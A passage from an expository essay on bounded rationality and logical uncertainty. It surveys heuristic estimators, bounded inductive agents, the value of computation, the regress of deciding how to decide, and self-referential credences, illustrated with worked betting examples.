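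These estimates leave out part of the doubt. The 2.8 per cent covers the possibility that sums and powers happen to coincide, but not the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection between them, which has to be estimated some other way.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave out Bayes' rule. They distinguish reasoning forwards, from a definition to its consequences, from reasoning backwards, from observed results to whatever probably produced them. Suppose a sum has 2^256 terms, and a person computes 1,000 chosen at random and finds that each is 7. Reasoning backwards, the person concludes that the average term is close to 7. An estimator that only reasons forwards corrects its estimates for those 1,000 terms but doesn't change its estimate for the rest. Christiano and colleagues accept that realistic reasoners need both, but they want a theory of forward reasoning, which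 they think others have neglected and which may explain why a result is true.

Later work has refined the list of properties. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, studies linearity and respect for proofs in the simpler setting of logical circuits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates a quantity at 10 and, given the same arguments, estimates that this figure is 2 too low, its original estimate should have been 12. Kosoy's optimal estimators have a similar property on average over many questions, whereas a heuristic estimator would need it for each expression.

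Of the theories that start from a computing budget, this theory comes closest to giving Savage's gambler a probability for a single digit. The default would be 0.1 until an argument connected that digit with something else. However, nobody has yet written the program that the theory specifies.

### Testing hypotheses by what they pay

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not use credences in mathematical claims. In one example, an agent chooses between a sure payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the binary digit of π at position 10^100. Bayesian decision theory implies only that the agent should compute the digit. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, it seems plainly rational to take the 0.6.

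Their agent faces an endless series of choices, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
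2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. In these tests, the total shortfall between promises and rewards must grow without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

Suppose that in round t the agent can choose either the digit at position 2^t or a guaranteed payment that varies by round. The hypothesis "take the guaranteed payment" always yields what it promises, so the agent's estimate can be below that payment only finitely often. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If nobody can predict these digits efficiently, this hypothesis earns 0.5 on average in tests, so the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 0.49 or more. The same holds for any promise below 0.5. By the first condition, the agent must also earn what it estimates. It can do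 so only if, in all but a vanishing share of rounds, it chooses the digit when the guaranteed payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent from an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(t × i²) in round t for the ith hypothesis on the list. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so one that has lost its wealth can eventually bid again, but the average paid out per round goes to zero. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list always recommends the digit and promises 0.7, while the certain payment is always 0.6. It loses an average of between 0.1 and 0.2 per test, and its allowance over a million rounds is about 14, enough for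 only about a hundred tests.

This agent estimates its own rewards, but it does not need to estimate how likely a digit is to be 1, and it does not use Bayes' rule. It is not dogmatic, because it keeps testing any hypothesis that continues to predict more reward than the agent expects. In the long run it also avoids Dutch books, because its average reward is at least as high as the reward guaranteed by any option it can efficiently identify. Like the dispatcher's program that keeps the shortest route found so far, it has no credences about calculations, but it meets a much more demanding standard.

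The standard covers only hypotheses that run within a smaller time budget than the agent's own. If the agent ran within the same time limit as the hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. That hypothesis would outbid the agent infinitely often, and the agent would never test it.

The theory also doesn't determine what an agent should do if it is offered the digit at position 10^100 only once. An agent could choose the digit over the 0.6 in each of its first thousand choices and still satisfy both conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify the best way to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture.

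## The cost of computing and the regress of doubt

Savage's gambler, who has a credence of 0.1 in each possible digit, can avoid a calculation that costs more than the prize by first working out what the answer would be worth. But working out that value also takes some computing, and so does deciding whether to work it out.

### What a calculation is worth

Hacking answered Savage with a bet on a digit that must be 0 or 1. A blind guess is worth 80 cents, and calculating the digit first is worth $2.40 before costs, as when, for example, a right answer wins $2.40 and a wrong one loses 80 cents. Calculating is therefore worth $1.60 more than guessing, before costs. If each step costs 25 cents, six steps cost $1.50 and seven cost $1.75, so the bettor should calculate when the answer takes six steps or fewer and guess otherwise.

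The $1.60 is the value of computation, the expected gain in the quality of a decision from one more piece of thinking, before subtracting its cost. It would be zero for a standard Bayesian, who is already certain of the digit. The comparison requires a theory such as Hacking's personal possibility, which allows a credence of 1/2 in each digit.

I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about free evidence implies that, under certain conditions, the value of computation is never negative. Suppose an agent must choose an act and can first learn which of several results is true. Let P(k) be its credence in result k, and V(a, k) the expected utility of act a given that result. The two plans are worth:

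- Choose now: the largest value, over all acts a, of the sum of P(k) × V(a, k) over all results k.
- Learn first: the sum over all results k of P(k) × the largest V(a, k) for that result.

Learning the result first is worth at least as much as choosing now, because the agent can still pick the same act but can also switch if the result makes another act better. It is worth more unless one act is best whatever the result. For Hacking's bettor, choosing now gives 0.5 × $2.40 − 0.5 × $0.80 = $0.80, and learning first gives $2.40.

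Good was answering A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) lists several people who reached similar results earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note, the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931, and Savage in 1954.

Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem's conclusion is false as a claim about all decisions. The proof assumes that learning the answer doesn't change what the acts are worth. If a quiz pays a bonus only to contestants who answer without calculating, a contestant can do worse by calculating, even if it takes no time or effort. The proof also assumes that the agent will conditionalise on what it learns, which is more plausible for the bettor than for someone searching for a proof.

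### Deciding when to stop

In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used the value of computation to control game-playing programs. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, derived a formula for the expected value of a single step of search, on the assumption that the program will move immediately afterwards. In general terms, the formula is

value of a step = expected worth of the best-looking move after the step − expected worth of the best-looking move now.

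Their program for the board game Othello always took the step with the highest estimated value. It soundly beat a program that used a standard search method and the same way of scoring positions, while examining significantly fewer positions.

Russell and Wefald also showed that an agent cannot in general assume that each step is the last. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two options. Option A pays $1 with probability 1/2. Option B pays $1 with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, and the agent has credence 1/2 in each. Before choosing, the agent can simulate B as often as it likes. In a game, a simulation might play random moves from some position to the end. Each success doubles the odds that B's probability is 2/3, and each failure halves them, so the agent's credence depends only on the difference between the numbers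 of successes and failures.

| Successes minus failures | Expected payoff of B | Better option now | Value of one more simulation, if it is the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 44.4 cents | A | 0 |
| 0 | 50 cents | Neither | 2.8 cents |
| 1 | 55.6 cents | B | 0 |

When B is one success ahead, one more simulation could make the options equal but couldn't make A better, so the formula gives it a value of zero. But two failures in a row would make A better. Suppose each simulation costs half a cent. An agent that assumes each simulation will be its last stops after one and makes 52.3 cents on average after costs. The best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average and makes 53.2 cents.

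Hay and colleagues show that the best policy can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Knowing B's true probability in advance would be worth 8.3 cents here, yet about one run in 660 lasts for at least 18 simulations, which cost 9 cents. Whenever successes and failures are equal again, the agent is back where it started, apart from the money it can't recover, so it should continue if it was right to begin. Hay and colleagues also prove that the average number of simulations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a simulation, or about 17 in this case.

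Many Go programs chose which moves to simulate using rules designed for gamblers at slot machines, where each trial wins or loses money. Simulating a bad move, however, takes no more computing time than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues argue that the slot-machine rules therefore lead programs to neglect moves that look poor at first, and that they provide no criterion for when to stop simulating. In their tests, rules based on the value of computation did better, both on single decisions and in Go.

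*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) extends the analysis to any procedure whose intermediate steps matter only through the resources they use and the final decision. Tuisov proves that a program following the common advice to do whatever computation is most informative can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. For example, suppose the dispatcher knows that one of two routes is a metre shorter than the other but has no idea which. Finding out would provide one bit of information and save half a metre on average. A third route is probably longer than both, but has a 1 per cent chance of being 10 kilometres shorter. Checking it would provide only 0.08 bits on average but save an average of 100 metres.

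Defenders of the requirement can draw another argument from these results. An agent that can stop calculating at any time needs a way to decide when to stop, and credences about what further calculation would find are a natural basis for that decision. Tuisov notes that such credences represent the uncertainty of an algorithm with limited resources, and that the problem itself need not involve any chance. Tuisov adds, however, that finding the best way to allocate computation is generally as hard as solving the original problem.

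### The regress

Suppose Hacking's bettor faces a calculation of five steps, but spends two steps finding out how long it is. All seven steps cost $1.75, which leaves 65 cents, so the bettor would have done better to guess. Calculating straight away would have left $1.15. Perhaps the bettor should have considered whether counting the steps was worth the cost, but that would have taken more steps.

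The difficulty can be set out as an argument:

1. A choice is rational only if the agent has first chosen rationally how much to think about it.
2. Choosing how much to think is a further choice.
3. So every rational choice requires an endless series of earlier ones.
4. No agent can complete an endless series of choices before acting.
5. So no agent ever chooses rationally.

A similar argument threatens the requirement. If an agent must work out its credence in a result before relying on that result, it needs a second computation. It then needs a third before it can rely on the second, and so on.

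People stop after a level or two. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin says the problem is to explain what would make it rational to stop.

Hacking replies that the bettor should disregard the cost of thinking at the last level, including the price of the calculation but treating the decision whether to calculate as free. This is reasonable if the decision costs a cent and the prize is $1,000. It is not reasonable in the five-step example, where the decision costs 50 cents and calculating would gain only 35 cents over guessing. The reply therefore works when the last cost is small. The agent need not first prove that it is small, since demanding a proof would restart the regress.

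Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, instead continues the regress until further levels add nothing. In one of Lipman's examples, an agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can also use a procedure for choosing between these acts, such as testing the number on a computer. The agent may be unsure whether the computer can do this, so Lipman adds procedures for choosing procedures, such as buying a book of algorithms. Each added set of options creates new uncertainty, which leads to further options for resolving it.

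Going through every finite level may not complete the list. A procedure could begin with a computation that first appears at level 1, follow it with one that first appears at level 2, and so on forever. It would then belong to no finite level. Lipman therefore continues past the finite levels using infinite ordinal numbers, which extend counting beyond the finite. If there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how much a single computation can reveal, the construction reaches a stage at which another level would add no options. The list then includes every way the agent could think about any item on it. Lipman assumes that the agent picks the item it perceives as best, since nobody would knowingly pick one that seemed worse.

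In Lipman's account, the modeller rather than the agent goes through the levels of the regress. This removes an apparent inconsistency in economists' models, which assume that people choose acts imperfectly because thinking takes effort, but choose their ways of thinking perfectly. The account doesn't determine how long anyone should think, because Lipman takes the agent's perceptions as given and the proof includes no method for constructing the final list. Even with the complete list, no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that same procedure.

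In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that a person choosing a savings plan faces anything like Lipman's infinite problem. A complete list of options may also contain no rational choice. Thorstad cites Philippe Mongin's finding that, in a related model, a solution exists only if deliberation leads to the same act whatever the facts are, which would make deliberation pointless.

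Jon Elster proposed ending the regress by accepting something good enough at some level and thinking no further. Thorstad replies that someone who does this must still decide what counts as good enough and in what order to search, and can deliberate about both.

Thorstad's own reply is to judge each level separately. Someone might book the first hotel room that costs under $150, lies within five miles of a conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it may lead them to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a mediocre one for $149. Herbert Simon, who founded the study of bounded rationality, counted behaviour as rational in one sense if it resulted from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad instead calls the method rational and the booking irrational, because no other method would have been better overall, but another room would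 have been.

On this view, premise 1 is false. Whether the booking is rational depends on the rooms available, and whether the method is rational depends on the methods available. Neither depends on an earlier decision about how to decide. An agent faces a problem at a level only if it has options there, and people probably have options only at the first few levels.

This is a good reply to the regress, but it doesn't determine which credences to use. Thorstad judges options by expected utility, which requires probabilities. If Savage's gambler is allowed a credence of 0.1 in each digit, it is rational for him both to skip the calculation and to pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if his digit is right. If the correct probabilities are those of a logically omniscient agent, skipping the calculation may still be rational, but buying a ticket on the wrong digit is not.

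### Judging the program instead of the choice

Good used "type II rationality" to mean maximising expected utility while allowing for the time and effort that thinking takes. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that finding the best sequence of computations for each decision may take longer than making the decision, so they recommend assessing whole programs instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if it has the program that performs best in its environment, out of all those its hardware can run. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long fails this test.

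To illustrate the difference, suppose half of the bets offered to Hacking's bettor need three steps of calculation and half need ten. Each step still costs 25 cents, and finding out which kind a bet is takes two steps.

| Program | Three-step bets | Ten-step bets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Always calculate | $1.65 | −$0.10 | $0.775 |
| Find out the length, then calculate or guess | $1.15 | $0.30 | $0.725 |
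| Calculate for three steps, then guess if there is no answer | $1.65 | $0.05 | $0.85 |

A bettor who could tell short calculations from long ones for free would do best to calculate the short ones and guess on the long ones, averaging $1.225. None of the four programs achieves that, and the best of them has a fixed time limit and no credences about its own calculation. But if finding out the length took one step, the program that does so would average $0.975 and be the best. Whether an agent should estimate the results of its own thinking therefore depends on how much computation the estimate takes and how much it improves the agent's choices.

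Russell and Subramanian begin with what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". Their test can favour a program that conditionalises on every intermediate result, but does not require one. The program with the time limit would fail the demand for Bayesian uncertainty about its own computations, although it makes more money than the other three.

Someone still has to use probabilities to compare the programs, because the averages in the table depend on half of the bets in the environment being short. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, explains how to use decision theory in this way without assuming that the agent itself holds the probabilities and utilities. On what Icard calls a thin conception, rationality is acting and deliberating in the way that best promotes what is good for the agent. The probabilities and utilities used to assess this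 may be the agent's own, or those of an engineer or a psychologist. The assessment identifies the best way for the agent to proceed, given its limits and what counts as going well.

A defender of the requirement can reply that this changes the subject from rationality to performance. Many philosophers think rationality concerns how an agent's beliefs fit together, and a thermostat can perform well without having beliefs. On that view, the fixed time limit could be an excellent design without making its user a rational believer. But this reply weakens the case for applying the requirement to all agents, because it leaves designers free to build an agent that performs better without being rational in this sense.

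### Credences about one's own credences

An agent that tried to represent everything about its own reasoning would need credences about its credences. The philosopher Michael Caie studied sentences that make this difficult. Let S be the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 1/2", and suppose the agent always knows its own credences exactly. If its credence in S is below 1/2, the agent knows that S is true and should have credence 1 in it. If its credence is 1/2 or more, it knows that S is false and should have credence 0. So whatever credence the agent has in S, it should have a different one.

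De Finetti's penalty is lowest here for incoherent credences. If the agent has credence 0.5 in S, then S is false, which gives a penalty of 0.25. Coherence then requires credence 0.5 in not-S, which adds another 0.25, and no coherent pair has a total penalty below 0.5. But not-S is true, so raising the credence in it to 1 would halve the total. The credences with the lowest penalty are therefore 0.5 in S and 1 in not-S, which add up to 1.5. Caie argued that rational credences can violate the probability axioms in such cases. One may object that the penalty is a poor guide here, because changing the credence in S can change whether S is true.

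Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász keep the axioms and give up exact self-knowledge. Their rule is that if an agent's credence in a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it lies between a and b. Applied to S, the rule works as follows:

- If the credence in S were below 0.5, the agent would be certain that it was below 0.5. It would then be certain of S, so its credence would be 1.
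- If the credence in S were above 0.5, the agent would be certain that it was above 0.5. It would then be certain that S was false, so its credence would be 0.
- The credence in S must therefore be exactly 0.5. The agent is certain that it lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower range on both sides of 0.5, but has credence 0.5 that it is below 0.5.

They prove that coherent credences can satisfy this rule for every sentence in a language that can describe those credences. No program could compute such credences for arithmetic, but a logical inductor's estimates of its own prices become accurate to a similar approximation.

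### Computations that run unchecked

An agent can have credences about its calculations, and credences about those credences, but it can't assess every computation before relying on it. Suppose one program adds up a column of figures and another estimates how likely the total is to be right. A third program could assess that estimate, but then nothing would have assessed the third program's output. If the first program assessed it, that would be another computation, and the agent would have to use the result unchecked. At any moment, a finite agent has completed only finitely many computations, so at least one of them hasn't been checked.

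The agent could avoid some of this work by adopting a standing credence, such as 0.999, that any operation it performs is correct. It would not have to compute this credence each time, and could apply it even to operations that use the credence itself. But to find its credence that ten independent operations were all correct, the agent would have to calculate 0.999¹⁰, which is about 0.99. It could lower the result to allow for a mistake in that calculation, but it would then have to rely on another calculation to decide how far to lower it.

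Conditionalising is also a computation. An agent that calculates P(H | E) relies on its own arithmetic. If relying on an unchecked computation made an agent dogmatic, every agent that revised its credences by Bayes' rule would be dogmatic.

An agent can rely on an unchecked computation without being dogmatic, as long as evidence could still change its mind. A bettor who multiplies two numbers without considering the chance of error can still redo the multiplication later or accept a correction from a friend. An agent can also have good reasons to check some computations and not others. If a check costs 25 cents and will catch an error one time in a hundred, it is worth making when an error would cost $100, because its expected benefit is $1. When an error would cost $10, the expected benefit is only 10 cents, so the agent does better to skip the check.
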